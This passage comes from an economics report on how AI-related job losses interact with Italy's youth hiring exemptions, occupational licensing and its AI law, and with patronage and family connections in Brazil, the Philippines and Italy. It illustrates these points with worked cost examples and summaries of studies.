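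The firm's workforce must also be larger than its average over the previous 12 months. That average includes temporary staff, so a firm that replaces an older temp with a young recruit when the temp's contract ends normally doesn't qualify for the exemption. Some former temps also have a legal right to priority when the firm next hires permanent staff, and an employer who ignores a written claim to that priority loses the exemption.

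These rules let an employer fill a post with a subsidised recruit if the previous holder resigned or retired, even though the workforce has not grown. An employer could therefore persuade a 58-year-old clerk to resign and replace her with a subsidised graduate.

Under these conditions, the exemption would do little for the office in the earlier example, which needed only 80 of its 100 clerks after installing AI. Because its workforce is shrinking, it could claim the exemption only for replacing its five retirees, and it wants to leave those posts empty. Subsidised hiring is more likely in growing firms. When older people who have lost their jobs apply there, they compete with young applicants whose hiring is subsidised, and the rules on dismissal and workforce size do not protect applicants.

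### From an exemption for everyone to an age limit

In 2015 Italy offered a more generous exemption with no age limit. The only requirement was that the recruit had not held a permanent job in the previous six months, so a 50-year-old qualified on the same terms as a graduate. Santoni and colleagues report that the exemption covered 1.5 million contracts, or 57% of that year's permanent hires and conversions of temporary contracts. The table shows how the main schemes changed.

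| Permanent hires made in | Who qualified | Contributions waived | Cap per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | any age, no permanent job in the past six months | 100% | €8,060 | 3 years |
| 2016 | as in 2015 | 40% | €3,250 | 2 years |
| 2018 | under 35, never had a permanent job | 50% | €3,000 | 3 years |
| 2025 (Youth Bonus) | under 35, never had a permanent job | 100% | €6,000 | 2 years |
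| 2026 (current rules) | under 35 and disadvantaged, for example by being out of work | 100% | €6,000 | 1 or 2 years |

The caps for 2025 and 2026 are higher in the South. The 2018 age limit of 35 was meant to last one year and then return to 30. At the end of 2019 the government restored the limit of 35 for all of that year, after employers had already made their hiring decisions.

Italy later had to justify the limit to the EU, which restricts state aid to firms. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.114799 (2024/N)* (2025), which approved the Youth Bonus, sets out Italy's case. Unemployment in 2023 was 13.4% among people aged 15 to 34 and below 8% in every older group. 60% of employees under 35 had permanent contracts, compared with 80% of those aged 35 and over. Almost 80% of new contracts for people under 30 were temporary.

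These figures are a good reason to help the young, but they show little about the prospects of someone who has just lost a job at 45. An age group can have low unemployment because most of its members have secure jobs, even if those who lose one struggle to find another.

Employers used the Youth Bonus 105,855 times in the first nine months of 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Recruitment, young and Mezzogiorno bonuses are reduced*. The government extended the bonus for January to April 2026 but cut it to 70% of contributions unless the firm's workforce grew, in which case it stayed at 100%. The decree of 30 April then repealed that extension and introduced the current exemption. INPS had not yet told employers how to apply for the reduced bonus, and parliament's researchers suggested clarifying whether the repeal also covered workers already hired. Employers who could not tell whether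 the bonus applied had less reason to hire because of it.

The current rules also changed who is eligible. The Youth Bonus excluded anyone who had ever held a permanent job, so an employer got no discount for hiring a 30-year-old clerk who had lost one. That clerk now qualifies after six months without regular work. A separate exemption, from August to December 2026, covers firms that give a permanent contract to a young temporary worker who has never had a permanent job.

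The age limit may move again. The 2027 budget bill would let firms deduct 140% of the cost of permanent recruits under 36 from their taxable profits, a saving that Il Sole 24 Ore's *Maxideduzione Ires* puts at 9.6% of that cost. The existing tax break covers only 14% of permanent hires, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Manovra 2027, solo un neoassunto su sette favorito dalla superdeduzione* (2026). The new limit would help an applicant of 35 but still exclude the 36-year-old man in Bologna. INPS lets firms combine the existing tax break with the contribution exemption. If that continues in 2027, the younger man's employer could save about €2,300 in tax as well as the €5,520 in contributions.

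### Who lost out to subsidised recruits?

Economists worry that a hiring incentive can fail in two ways. An employer may take the money for someone it would have hired anyway, which is called deadweight. Or it may choose an eligible applicant over an ineligible one, which is called substitution. Older workers face this second risk when the incentive is for hiring the young.

Italy's 2018 age limit allows a test of both. *The temporary impact of permanent employment incentives* (Cantarella, Maurizio and Serti, 2025) uses Tuscan job contract records to follow people on temporary contracts who had never had a permanent one. It compares people turning 34, who qualified, with people turning 36, who did not, before and after the rule took effect. The incentive raised the share whom employers made permanent that year by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, roughly a third of the average rate of about 4%.

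To look for substitution, the researchers replaced the 36-year-olds in the comparison with people aged 37, 38 and 39. The result hardly changed, although it should have if firms had passed over workers just above the age limit. The researchers also found no sign that eligible temps did better in workplaces where more of their colleagues of similar age were ineligible.

These checks cannot detect displacement that affects older jobseekers of all ages equally. Suppose subsidised recruits take 100 openings that would otherwise have gone to some of 5,000 jobseekers aged 36 to 60. If the loss is spread evenly, each older jobseeker's chance of a job falls by two percentage points, and comparing 36-year-olds with 39-year-olds shows no effect. The Tuscan sample also leaves out anyone who has ever held a permanent job, which excludes most people who lose a long-standing job at 45.

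The gain for the young did not last either. Cantarella and colleagues found that one to four years later, the eligible group's chance of holding a permanent contract was not significantly different. They conclude that firms had only brought forward promotions they would have made anyway. In that case the incentive cost the state money and probably did older workers little harm.

Genovese (2025) reports more positive results for the same policy in *The Role of Payroll Tax Incentives on Youth Employment and Wages*. He found that firms hired significantly more eligible people, on both temporary and permanent contracts, and that young workers became more likely to move into permanent jobs. The two studies measure partly different things because Cantarella's team excluded outside hires. Genovese also found that the tax cut had little or no effect on wages, so employers kept the saving. Higher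 pay for young recruits would have narrowed the difference in cost between them and older applicants.

Evidence from other countries mostly points the same way on substitution. Cantarella and colleagues summarise several studies:

- Sweden cut payroll taxes for all young workers in 2007–2009. Saez, Schoefer and Seim found that employment in the target group rose by 2 to 3 percentage points and that firms with many young workers also expanded their total workforce.
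- A Belgian subsidy for unemployed young people raised their chance of a private-sector job by about 10 points in the first year, with minimal losses among slightly older people.
- A French subsidy for low-wage hires in 2009 displaced neither existing staff nor recruits who did not qualify.

Sweden provides the strongest evidence that young people's gains need not come at older people's expense. Firms there grew, which would not have happened if they had merely replaced older workers with younger ones. But a firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors, as French and Spanish firms did when they bought robots, and older workers at those competitors may then lose their jobs.

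Evidence from an Italian incentive without an age limit is also encouraging. *Taxing the Gender Gap* found that the contribution cut for unemployed women that began in 2013 produced lasting growth in women's employment with no loss of jobs among men. But women may have gained for reasons that do not apply to age, for instance if the cut led some employers to drop a prejudice against women.

### When the discount ends

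A subsidised job can also end in a second job loss. Ardito, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the End of Hiring Incentives*, studied the 2015 exemption in a large north-western region with about 7% of Italy's workforce. They compared recruits who qualified with those who did not because they had held a permanent job in the previous six months. They made the same comparison for people hired in 2010, when there was no such exemption, and followed both groups for up to five years.

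While the subsidy lasted, eligible workers were less likely to leave their jobs than similar workers without it. The extra departures peaked in the month the three-year exemption ran out. The researchers found no long-term gain in the recruits' chances of staying in work with any employer, and the end of the subsidy hurt workers with little education or experience most. The scheme covered all ages, so the result applies to older recruits too. However, a study by Modena and others, cited by Ardito and colleagues, found that subsidised contracts were more likely to last beyond three years.

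Part of the pattern may be explained by which firms use subsidies. Santoni and colleagues found that firms with lower pay, lower productivity and higher staff turnover relied more on the 2015 exemption. A clerk who lost a well-paid job at an insurer may therefore find that subsidised openings are mainly at firms with low pay and high turnover.

A discount may also fail to increase hiring. *The (In)effectiveness of Targeted Payroll Tax Reductions* examined an Italian reform that raised payroll contributions for apprentices but gave firms with up to nine employees a large discount. The discount did not increase these firms' demand for apprentices, so it subsidised apprentices they would have taken on anyway.

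These results also weaken the case for simply giving older jobseekers a hiring discount of their own. Desiere and Cockx studied the end of a Belgian subsidy for hiring older long-term unemployed people, and concluded that the subsidy had mostly created short-lived jobs. A similar exemption might get a 45-year-old man in Bologna hired sooner, but it might not keep him in the job for long.

### If AI is the reason for the job loss

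The firms in these evaluations made their hiring decisions before generative AI was in common use, so any claim about how the incentives would work alongside AI is an inference.

Youth incentives reach some of the people who seem to be losing most. In France, permanent hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI fell much more for people in their twenties than for older workers. Italy's current exemption covers everyone under 25, and graduates under 35 who finished full-time education within the past two years and have not yet had a regular job. A young accountant or translator whom a firm no longer recruits may well qualify.

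Whether the discount is large enough depends on how much of the work AI can do. An AI system that does the whole of a clerk's job for €5,000 a year will still be far cheaper than a young clerk at €24,000. If AI does only part of the job, the exemption could change the firm's decision. If a beginner's remaining work is worth €27,000 a year, for example, the firm would hire her at €24,000 but not at €29,520. After 12 months her cost returns to €29,520, and the firm loses €2,520 a year on her unless she has learned enough to do more valuable work. In that case the incentive gives a beginner time to gain experience, which AI may be taking away by doing the simpler tasks. A firm that offers no training would have reason to let her go when the discount ends, as many firms did after 2015.

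A 45-year-old applicant whose work was worth €27,000 would get no such chance in Bologna. His position compared with younger applicants also changes as he searches. Suppose AI replaces him and a 30-year-old colleague on the same day, and both draw unemployment benefit of €1,000 a month for up to two years. Italy offers employers who hire someone on unemployment benefit 20% of the recruit's remaining benefit, regardless of age. At the start, an employer would therefore receive €4,800 for hiring either man.

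| Months since the job loss | Incentive for hiring the man of 45 | Best incentive for hiring the man of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €4,800 | €4,800 |
| 6 | €3,600 | €5,520 |
| 12 | €2,400 | €5,520 |
| 24 | none | €11,040 |

If both men apply for the €24,000 job and the current rules stay in force, the younger man's discount grows the longer he is out of work, while the older man's disappears. At first, age makes no difference between them, but both have to compete with recent graduates, who bring the full exemption from the start.

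So far, few studies have found AI pushing experienced staff out of work. While that holds, a hiring incentive for the young targets roughly the right people, and the studies of substitution suggest that it does little harm to older workers. If AI begins to cause large numbers of dismissals, more 45-year-old men will be looking for work while employers get a discount for hiring younger people.

A public employment service could help those men without making anyone else more expensive to hire, but Italy spent only 0.02% of GDP a year on such services between 2009 and 2022, about a tenth of what it spent on employment subsidies, according to Rizza and colleagues. Drawing on Italian newspapers and parliamentary debates from 2014 to 2020, they argue that employers' organisations contributed to this by presenting high labour costs as the main obstacle to jobs. Training, which a clerk might need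 if AI had taken over most of the work, received 0.13% of GDP.

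## Do licences and degree requirements protect some workers and shut out others?

More training would help the 45-year-old clerk in Bologna only if somebody then let him do the work. Suppose he left school with an accounting diploma, kept a company's books for twenty years and never went to university. After losing his job to AI, he could run into three different barriers:

- The law may reserve the work for people with a licence, so no employer may give it to him, however good he is.
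- An employer or a collective agreement may ask for a degree, although any adult may legally do the job. Koumenta and Pagliero, in *Measuring Prevalence and Labour Market Impacts of Occupational Regulation in the EU*, give the example of a bank that wants its clerks to have degrees.
- He may have the skills but no certificate to prove it. He can close a year's accounts, but only his old manager has seen him do it.

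The same barriers protect people who still have jobs, though not equally well. A licence obliges clients to pay a qualified person even when software could do the task. A degree requirement offers no such protection, because the employer who set it can buy an AI system instead of hiring a graduate. A clerk's uncertified skills protect him only while he stays at his firm, because his manager knows their value and other employers don't.

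### How many jobs need a licence

Koumenta and Pagliero use a 2015 survey of people in all 28 countries then in the EU to estimate that about 22% of workers need a licence, and that having one raises pay by about 4%. They estimate that licensing reduces employment by up to 705,000 jobs, because easier entry could let 3% to 9% more people work in a given profession. They warn that a single survey is a weak basis for estimating effects on employment.

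Licensing doesn't closely match AI exposure. Licences cover 35% of plant and machine operators but only 26% of professionals, and a bookkeeper employed by a private Italian firm doesn't need one.

*Regulated occupations in Italy* (Mocetti, Rizzica and Roma, 2019) matches the national labour force survey with the EU's list of regulated professions. It counts 146 regulated occupations with 5.4 million workers, or 24% of everyone in work. Among graduates, the share is 52%. About 2.3 million of these 5.4 million people work in professions such as law, accounting and medicine, where practitioners have to join a professional body called an order.

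The researchers then compared people's occupations one year apart. After they allowed for age, sex, education, province and sector, workers in regulated occupations were about four percentage points less likely to be new to the job, compared with an average likelihood of about 17%. The likelihood was 0.6 points lower for each extra year of compulsory education or training.

The gap was 3.7 points for people moving from another job and 1.8 points for people who had been out of work, which is some evidence against the idea that licences mainly hurt people who have lost a job. Still, only 18% of jobless people who found work went into a regulated occupation. These jobless people include new graduates, so the share is probably lower among displaced workers in their forties.

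Employees in regulated occupations earned about 9% more than similar workers, and those in professions with an order about 18% more. In 2011 the government abolished set fees for professional services and shortened some training, and the pay advantage shrank. Mocetti and colleagues report that entry rose too, but the increase disappears when they compare the professions only with other highly skilled jobs. The reform seems to have affected insiders' pay more than entry.

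### What Italy's AI law allows

All of this evidence predates generative AI, so it cannot show whether a licence protects anyone from it. Italy has since written rules on the question in its AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), which has an article on the "intellectual professions", including law and accountancy.

Article 13 allows professionals to use AI only for instrumental tasks and tasks that support their work, and the intellectual work that the client is paying for must prevail. Professionals must also tell clients about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and complete language. The article sets no penalty and gives no test for when intellectual work prevails.

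Suppose an accountant's practice prepares 600 tax returns a year. For each one, a trainee spends three hours collecting documents and entering figures, and the accountant spends an hour checking and signing it. The trainee's work totals 1,800 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the practice buys an AI system that cuts preparation to half an hour per return, 1,500 of those hours disappear.

Whether this is lawful depends on how a court would measure "prevail":

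- If the court asks whether people still do the work that requires judgement, the practice has complied, because the accountant checks every return as before.
- If the court compares hours, AI has taken over two and a half of the original four, and human work no longer prevails.

Even under the stricter reading, the practice could use AI for almost two hours of work per return, and the trainee would lose nearly 1,200 hours a year. Article 13 permits AI for support tasks, which make up most of a trainee's work.

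The accountant fares better, but mainly because older laws reserve certain tasks for licence holders. Article 13 of the AI law limits how professionals use AI but not how their clients use it, so a shopkeeper can ask a chatbot how to record an expense instead of calling an accountant. The AI law goes further for medicine and the courts, where it leaves treatment decisions to doctors and all decisions on the law, the facts and the evidence to judges.

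The duty to inform clients may cost professionals money. A client who learns that software prepared the return may ask for a lower fee, and accountants have had no set fees to point to since the 2011 reform. The law could also raise fees, because it required the government to write rules within twelve months that would allow "fair pay" to vary with the responsibility and risk of using AI. Under the same rules, professional orders and trade associations are to provide AI training. A higher fee for risk would go to the accountant who signs, and the law does not require sharing it with a trainee.

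A licence does not guarantee a living either. According to figures from Il Sole 24 Ore, 4,082 people joined the register of Italian lawyers in 2025 and 6,931 left. Almost twice as many women left as joined. Some of those who left will have retired, and the figures do not show whether AI played any part.

### Fewer places to qualify

A traineeship is a legal step towards the licence. If practices need less preparatory work, they have less reason to take trainees, and fewer people can qualify even though nobody has tightened the rules. This is an inference from how the licence works, but it fits the fall in junior hiring elsewhere in jobs exposed to AI.

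Italy is improving conditions for trainees. The Senate has approved a bill that would make traineeships paid in 15 professions with about 700,000 members, according to Fondazione Inarcassa's *Studi, il tirocinio va retribuito*. Informazione Fiscale's *Riforma delle professioni* (2026) reported in August that the bill had gone to the lower house. For lawyers, a decree already in force since 26 November introduces minimum pay for those who work for a single firm and a new state exam from 2027, according to NT+ Diritto's *Riforma forense in “Gazzetta”* (2026).

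Paying trainees helps those who find a place, but it also raises the cost of taking them on just as AI lowers the value of their work. In the firing-cost model, that is a reason to hire fewer. A subsidy can offset this. According to AteneoWeb's *Cassa Commercialisti* (2025), the accountants' pension fund is paying supervising accountants €500 a month per trainee in 2026, from a budget of €5 million. That is enough for about 830 trainees for a full year.

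### Who gets the places now

If traineeships become scarce, family connections may matter more. Aina and Nicoletti (2018), in *The intergenerational transmission of liberal professions*, followed everyone who graduated from 22 Italian public universities in 2002 and 2003. About 13% went on to practise a licensed profession such as law, accountancy or architecture. Graduates whose fathers practised one were 9 percentage points more likely to do so than those whose fathers ran a business, and 16 points more likely than those whose fathers were manual workers.

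Aina and Nicoletti split the path into a profession into four steps: choosing a suitable degree, completing the traineeship, passing the exam and starting to practise. After allowing for the education of parent and child, they found that having a professional father made no difference to the choice of degree or the exam result, but did affect whether the child completed the traineeship and started to practise. They cannot separate favouritism from honest advantages, such as knowing how an office works or inheriting one.

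The bar exam may not always have been so neutral. Local committees marked it until 2004, when the authorities began assigning papers at random to committees elsewhere, according to Bamieh and Cintolesi in *Intergenerational transmission in regulated professions and the role of familism*. An earlier study by Basso and Pellizzari, summarised by Aina and Nicoletti, found that lawyers whose surnames were common in the local register started their careers younger, and that this link weakened after a reform of the marking. Most of the law graduates whom Aina and Nicoletti followed would have sat the exam under the new system.

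*Knocking on parents' doors* (Mocetti, Roma and Rubolino, 2018) tested whether regulation itself keeps professions in the family. It used survey data on people aged 19 to 25 who lived with their parents (about 92% of that age group) and recorded whether each was studying for a parent's profession. Children of professionals were nearly eight times as likely to study for a parent's profession as other young people were to choose the same degree.

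The researchers scored how strict the rules were for 14 professions before and after the reforms of 2006 and 2011, and compared families in these professions with those of similarly skilled workers outside them. Together, the two reforms reduced the share of children following their parents into a profession by 3.7 percentage points, about a third of the average. The effect was larger among children who had finished school late, which suggests that strict rules had helped weaker candidates whose parents were already in the profession.

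One result complicates the case against licences, because the whole effect came from rules on how professionals compete, such as set fees and limits on advertising. In some professions, outsiders had fairer chances where entry requirements were stricter. An exam marked by strangers may therefore be one of the less unfair parts of the system, and abolishing it could make connections matter more.

### The clerk's way in

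The clerk in Bologna has four options. He can look for another bookkeeping job, which needs no licence, but AI has just replaced him in that kind of work. He can sit a competitive exam for a public job. Or he can qualify for either section of the accountants' register. An exam notice from Università di Parma (2026) lists the qualifications for each. "Accounting experts", in section B, need a three-year degree in economics or business, and full accountants, in section A, also need a master's degree. Both must complete a traineeship, which the 2011 reform capped at 18 months, and pass a state exam.

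The table shows what this would cost him, assuming he studies full time, could otherwise have earned €24,000 a year, pays €1,500 a year in university fees, earns €800 a month as a trainee and retires at 67. The exam fee and the order's yearly subscription would add a little more.

| | Section B | Section A |
|---|---|---|
| Years of study | 3 | 5 |
| Traineeship | 18 months | 18 months |
| Age when qualified | 49½ | 51½ |
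| Lost pay and university fees | €98,100 | €149,100 |
| Pay rise needed to recover the cost | 23% | 40% |

A 19-year-old who took the section B route at the same cost would need a pay rise of only about 9%, because she would have 43 years to earn the money back. The clerk's unemployment benefit would run out before he finished his degree. The 18% pay advantage in professions with an order would not by itself cover his costs, although that figure compares people with equal education, and the degree might also raise his pay.

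A new reform could shorten the route. Parliament gave it final approval on 11 November 2026, according to Teleborsa's *Commercialisti* (2026), and it takes effect on 8 December (*Riforma commercialisti*, 2026). It provides for a traineeship during the degree course (NT+ Fisco, *Commercialisti, lunedì arriva alla Camera la riforma dell’ordinamento*, 2026). If the clerk could do all 18 months while studying and still earn €800 a month, the cost of section B would fall to €62,100 and the pay rise he needs would fall to about 14%. But the reform only instructs the government to write the detailed rules within twelve months, according to the Senate's notes.

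He would still have to find a practice willing to train him in his late forties, even though its AI system already does much of a trainee's work. Accounting jobs are also among the most exposed in the French study of hiring, so he might then need to start again.

His fourth option is to work for himself, keeping the books of small firms without calling himself an accountant. The Senato's text of the bill on the 15 professions would state the principle behind this, that any task the law does not assign to particular professions is open to all professionals. That would give him a right to compete, but it would not protect him from losing clients who prefer cheap software.

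### Degrees on paper and skills without one

Most displaced clerks will face a degree requirement in a job advertisement long before they need a licence. In 2024 only 21.6% of Italians aged 25 to 64 had completed higher education, and 30% of those aged 25 to 34, according to Soldani's OECD chapter *Engaging youth in the labour market amid population ageing*. An employer who insists on a degree excludes nearly four in five working-age adults. Such requirements exclude a larger share of older workers, who entered office jobs when a school diploma was enough.

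Employers have an understandable reason to require degrees. If 200 people apply for an accounts job and 60 have degrees, the requirement saves the manager from reading 140 applications. She may miss the best bookkeeper among the 140, but she cannot easily tell which one that is. When AI cuts the number of openings, each vacancy is likely to attract more graduates, so she gives up less by considering only them. This is a prediction that nobody has tested for AI in Italy.

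A certificate for skills learned at work would make the degree requirement less necessary. Italy has had a national framework for such certificates since 2013, and universities may count some work experience towards a degree. If a university let the clerk skip one year of his three-year degree, he would save €25,500. But a skills certificate alone would not get him into the accountants' exam, because Parma's notice accepts only degrees.

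### Quality and liability

The usual argument for licensing is that clients cannot judge the work. Someone who gets poor tax advice may not find out until the tax office contacts them years later. A licence guarantees a minimum of training and gives the client a named person to hold responsible. AI strengthens this argument in one respect, because a chatbot's wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one.

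The evidence that licences improve quality is weak, though quality is hard to measure. Mocetti, Rizzica and Roma review several studies and find none in which stricter rules improved the service. Stricter licensing of American dentists raised their earnings but not their patients' dental health, and stricter requirements for doctors in Israel were associated with lower quality. Koumenta and Pagliero also found that how hard it is for clients to judge an occupation's work does not explain well whether EU countries license it.

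They describe a milder alternative, certification, in which the state tests people and may protect a title but lets anyone do the work. In their data, certified workers seemed able to invest more in training than licensed ones, though no law required it. Under certification, the clerk could prove what he knows by passing a test at 45, without spending three years at university. Clients who wanted a full accountant could still choose one. For work where a mistake can ruin a client, the law could keep the licence and require the person who signs to carry insurance, whether a trainee or an AI system prepared the papers.

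## How do patronage and personal connections decide who keeps a job?

The clerk in Bologna might not need an accountant's licence if he knew the right person. A councillor could find him a temporary post in a town hall, or a firm that wants the councillor's goodwill could hire him. Someone without such a connection would then miss out on the job. The studies of these practices show how connections affect who gets a job, but they all use data from before AI did much office work, so any conclusion about AI is an inference.

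### Party supporters in Brazil's town halls

The most detailed evidence on patronage comes from Brazil, where municipalities employ more than half of all public workers. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) links records of all registered jobs from 1997 to 2014 to about two million people who had run for a local council or donated to a campaign. It uses elections that the mayor won by less than five percentage points to separate the effect of winning from other differences between parties. Luck plays a large part in close races, and before these elections, supporters of the two sides were equally likely to have public jobs.

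In the four years after the election, 22.5% of the losing side's supporters had a public job. The share was 10.5 points higher among the winner's supporters, with a larger gain for council candidates (12.4 points) than for donors (6.7). It also rose with the votes or money a supporter had brought in.

| Type of public job | Losing side's supporters in such jobs | Extra share among the winner's supporters |
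|---|---|---|
| Managers | 2.8% | +5.3 points |
| Lower-level office staff, such as administrative assistants | 5.0% | +3.1 points |
| Skilled front-line staff, such as teachers and nurses | 9.4% | +1.2 points |
| Other front-line staff, such as drivers and cleaners | 4.9% | +1.3 points |

The gains were largest in office work. The winner's supporters were 62% more likely than the loser's to have a lower-level office job, the kind of work most exposed to AI.

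Colonnelli and colleagues found little evidence that mayors hire supporters because they share the party's ideas or because the party knows which of them are capable. Candidates who had recently switched parties gained almost as much as loyal ones, and supporters in neighbouring towns that the party did not govern gained nothing. When the party lost the next election, its supporters quickly lost their public jobs, which is hard to explain if they had proved good at them.

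The least qualified supporters gained most. But Brollo and colleagues, cited by Colonnelli's team, found no significant sign of this among ordinary party members, so the pattern may apply mainly to candidates and donors. Barbosa and Ferreira (2023) estimate that patronage explains slightly more than half of the large rise in public employees with party ties since Brazil's return to democracy.

The 10.5-point gap comes partly from rewards to the winning side's supporters and partly from people who lost public jobs, or missed out on them, because their side lost. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, the share of the losing side's supporters with public jobs fell after the election.

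### Exams, and the posts that bypass them

Brazil fills most public jobs through a competitive exam, the *concurso público*, which has written and oral parts designed for each job. About 70% of public jobs between 1997 and 2014 went to people who had passed one. They get tenure after three years, and the state can then dismiss them only for misconduct and after a court ruling.

The law exempts three kinds of post:

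- "commissioned posts" for managers and administrative assistants
- "positions of trust", which are similar but open only to existing civil servants
- temporary jobs that meet an exceptional public need

Some mayors stretch these exemptions. In 2015 a public prosecutor accused the mayor of Belo Jardim of illegally hiring 574 teachers on temporary contracts. Colonnelli and colleagues found that the winning candidate's supporters were 106% more likely than the losing candidate's to have a job that required no exam, and 21% more likely to have one that required an exam. The exam seems to limit patronage without preventing it, and officials have reportedly leaked answers or altered the list of successful candidates.

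Suppose a Brazilian town hall has 100 clerks, 70 with tenure and 30 in temporary posts, and AI reduces the number it needs to 85. The mayor cannot dismiss tenured clerks for lack of work, so all 15 job losses fall on the temporary clerks, much as they did in the office with a high firing cost. The mayor can then keep the 15 temporary clerks who are most useful to the party.

Suppose AI leaves a town hall with enough work for only 15 of its 30 clerks. If a new party has just won, its mayor could dismiss all 30 and give the 15 remaining posts to her own supporters, so twice as many people would lose their jobs as AI had replaced. She could instead keep all 30 posts as rewards for supporters, at the taxpayers' expense. In either case the town hall would have no reason to hold an exam for new clerks, so people who had never worked there but were studying for the exam would lose their chance of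 a job.

### Why graduates wait for public jobs

Exams protect applicants without connections only if they can afford to prepare for them. In Brazil, public jobs pay 14% to 23% more than similar private ones, depending on the type of work, and they are much more secure. Suppose a graduate of 25 could earn 30,000 reais a year in a private office or 36,000 in a public one, and will retire at 65. If studying full time gives her a one-in-four chance of a public job, the expected gain is 1,500 reais for each year of work that remains. Ignoring discounting, she can afford to study for *n* years as long as

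1,500 × (40 − n) > 30,000 × n

which gives about 1.9 years. If AI makes junior office jobs so scarce that she could expect only 15,000 reais a year from private work while she is studying, the limit rises to 3.6 years. But AI could also reduce the number of public posts. If her chance of success fell to one in eight, the limit would return to 1.9 years.

Evidence from India suggests that people keep seeking government jobs even when few are available. The economist Kunal Mangal studied the state of Tamil Nadu, which froze much of its recruitment in the early 2000s. Young men there spent more time out of work, probably studying for exams, and the most affected groups earned less a decade later. In 2018 more than 20 million people applied for roughly 100,000 jobs on India's railways.

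From the 1960s, Egypt promised university graduates public jobs. By the 1990s it could no longer hire them quickly, and the wait had grown to about a decade. Graduates whose families could support them were best placed to wait.

If AI reduces junior hiring in private offices, these queues will probably grow. Applicants who need to earn straight away are the most likely to drop out, even if they would have done well in the exam.

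### Politicians' relatives in the Philippines and Italy

Some politicians also help their own families. Fafchamps and Labonne (2016), in *Do Politicians' Relatives get Better Jobs?*, used data on 20 million people in 709 Philippine municipalities, collected between 2008 and 2010 for an anti-poverty programme. They counted anyone who shared a middle or last name with a local politician, or lived with someone who did, as a relative. People in the same municipality who share a surname are usually related, because the Spanish colonial authorities gave each family there a different surname in the nineteenth century.

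Researchers compared relatives of politicians in office with relatives of people who won office only in 2010, after the survey. Both groups came from politically successful families, but only the first had a relative in office at the time of the survey. Having a relative in office raised the chance of a managerial job by 0.48 percentage points, an increase of more than 19%. The gain went mostly to people with some university education, and it was 45% smaller for women than for men.

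Relatives of candidates who narrowly lost were less likely to be managers, which suggests that connections can also hurt. Comparing winners' relatives with losers' relatives therefore measures favour and punishment together, as does the Brazilian comparison of winners' and losers' supporters. Fafchamps and Labonne quote a Philippine civil service lawyer describing how a new mayor treats existing staff: "resign or I'll file a case against you".

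The Philippine data do not separate public from private jobs. Gagliarducci and Manacorda's *Politics in the Family* (2016) examines private firms in Italy, where politicians have no formal say in hiring. The researchers combined social security records for about a million private-sector employees with a list of some 500,000 people who held political office between 1985 and 2011. Italian tax codes contain the first three consonants of a person's surname and a code for their place of birth. The researchers treated people who matched on both as family, corrected for false matches, and followed workers' earnings as their relatives entered and left office.

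Having a relative in office raised a worker's private earnings by about €700 a year, or 3.5%. For a politician with six close relatives born in the same town, the relatives' combined gain would be €4,200 a year. If relatives by marriage and those born elsewhere gained as much, the total could reach €16,800, close to the pay of one full-time job. The gains continued after the politician left office.

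The published version of the study estimates that winning an office brought a politician's family an extra €10,000 of private earnings, and that family ties to politicians account for at least 0.4% of private employment, according to the American Economic Association's *Clean hands and dirty jobs* (2020). Gains were larger where officials had bigger budgets or more power to regulate an industry. Unlike the working paper, the published version found no evidence that gains were larger for relatives of politicians at the highest levels of government, perhaps because the public watches those politicians more closely.

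A firm that values a connection will keep a worker it would otherwise let go. In the firing-cost model, a firm lets a temporary contract lapse when the yearly saving *s* is above zero. If the worker's connection is worth *c* a year to the firm, for example because a permit arrives sooner, it lets the contract lapse only when

s > c

Suppose an AI system does part of a temporary clerk's work, so that the firm would save €4,000 a year by dismissing her. If her uncle is a councillor whose goodwill is worth €5,000 a year to the firm, it keeps her but dismisses a colleague who does the same job without such a connection. Once AI does all of the work and the saving rises to €25,000, she loses her job too, unless her uncle's goodwill is worth more than that. As with dismissal law, connections would protect people best while AI does only part of their job.

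The effect on applicants without connections depends on how many jobs go to those who have them. Suppose a town has 20 office vacancies a year and 100 applicants. Ten applicants have connections, and they take four of the jobs. The other 90 compete for the remaining 16, so each has a chance of about 18%. If AI cuts the vacancies to ten and the connected applicants still take four, the chance for the others falls to 6.7%. If the connected applicants took one-fifth of the jobs, as before, it would fall to 8.9%. AI causes most of the fall in this example, and connections make it somewhat worse.

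Politicians' relatives make up 0.4% of private employment, far too few to have this effect across Italy. The figure is a minimum and leaves out friends and business associates, but it suggests that political nepotism matters more in particular towns and industries than in the labour market as a whole.

### When does a recommendation carry information?

People often find work through friends and relatives, without a politician's help. This is still the main route in Italy, according to Francesca Bergamante, who runs a survey of 45,000 people for the public research institute Inapp. She thinks it puts young people with a weaker family background at a disadvantage (Melis 2025, *Obstacles include inadequate wages and informal networks to find work*). In the survey, 34% of jobseekers aged 18 to 29 had found no openings, and another 35% had found only unsatisfactory ones.

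A recommendation can help an employer choose well. A clerk's old manager can tell another firm that he is able to close a year's accounts, which his diploma doesn't show. The manager also has a reputation to protect, so she is unlikely to recommend somebody incompetent. A cousin's request to hire the clerk as a favour gives the firm almost no information about his work.

Pay offers a clue to which kind of recommendation is more common. If recommendations mainly helped employers find good workers, people hired through them should earn at least as much as similar people hired in other ways. Ponzo and Scoppa (2010), in *The Use of Informal Networks in Italy*, used Bank of Italy survey data and found that people hired through informal contacts earned less, after controlling for worker and firm characteristics. Informal contacts were most common among people with little education, in small firms,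 in low-productivity jobs and in poorer regions.

This result fits favouritism, but it may also mean that people turn to relatives when they have few other options. The result may also depend on who makes the introduction. Sylos Labini argues in *Social Networks and Wages* that research on informal contacts and pay should separate family ties from professional ones, because their effects may differ.

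The timing of earnings gains is stronger evidence of patronage, because a worker's ability does not change when a relative wins an election. In Italy, earnings rose when a relative took office. But such gains can have other causes. *Dynastic Political Rents?* (Folke, Persson and Rickne, 2017) found that in Sweden the earnings of new mayors' children rose by about 15%, while the mayors' siblings gained nothing. Job and address records suggested that the children earned more because they were more likely to put off higher education and work in their home town, not because the mayors had steered jobs to them.

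If AI makes it easy to write a polished application, employers may rely more on people they know. That would help the clerk if his old manager is well regarded, because she can vouch for his twenty years of work. It would do little for a graduate who has never had a manager, and most of the hiring losses measured so far have fallen on people early in their careers.

### Public jobs for people whom firms don't hire

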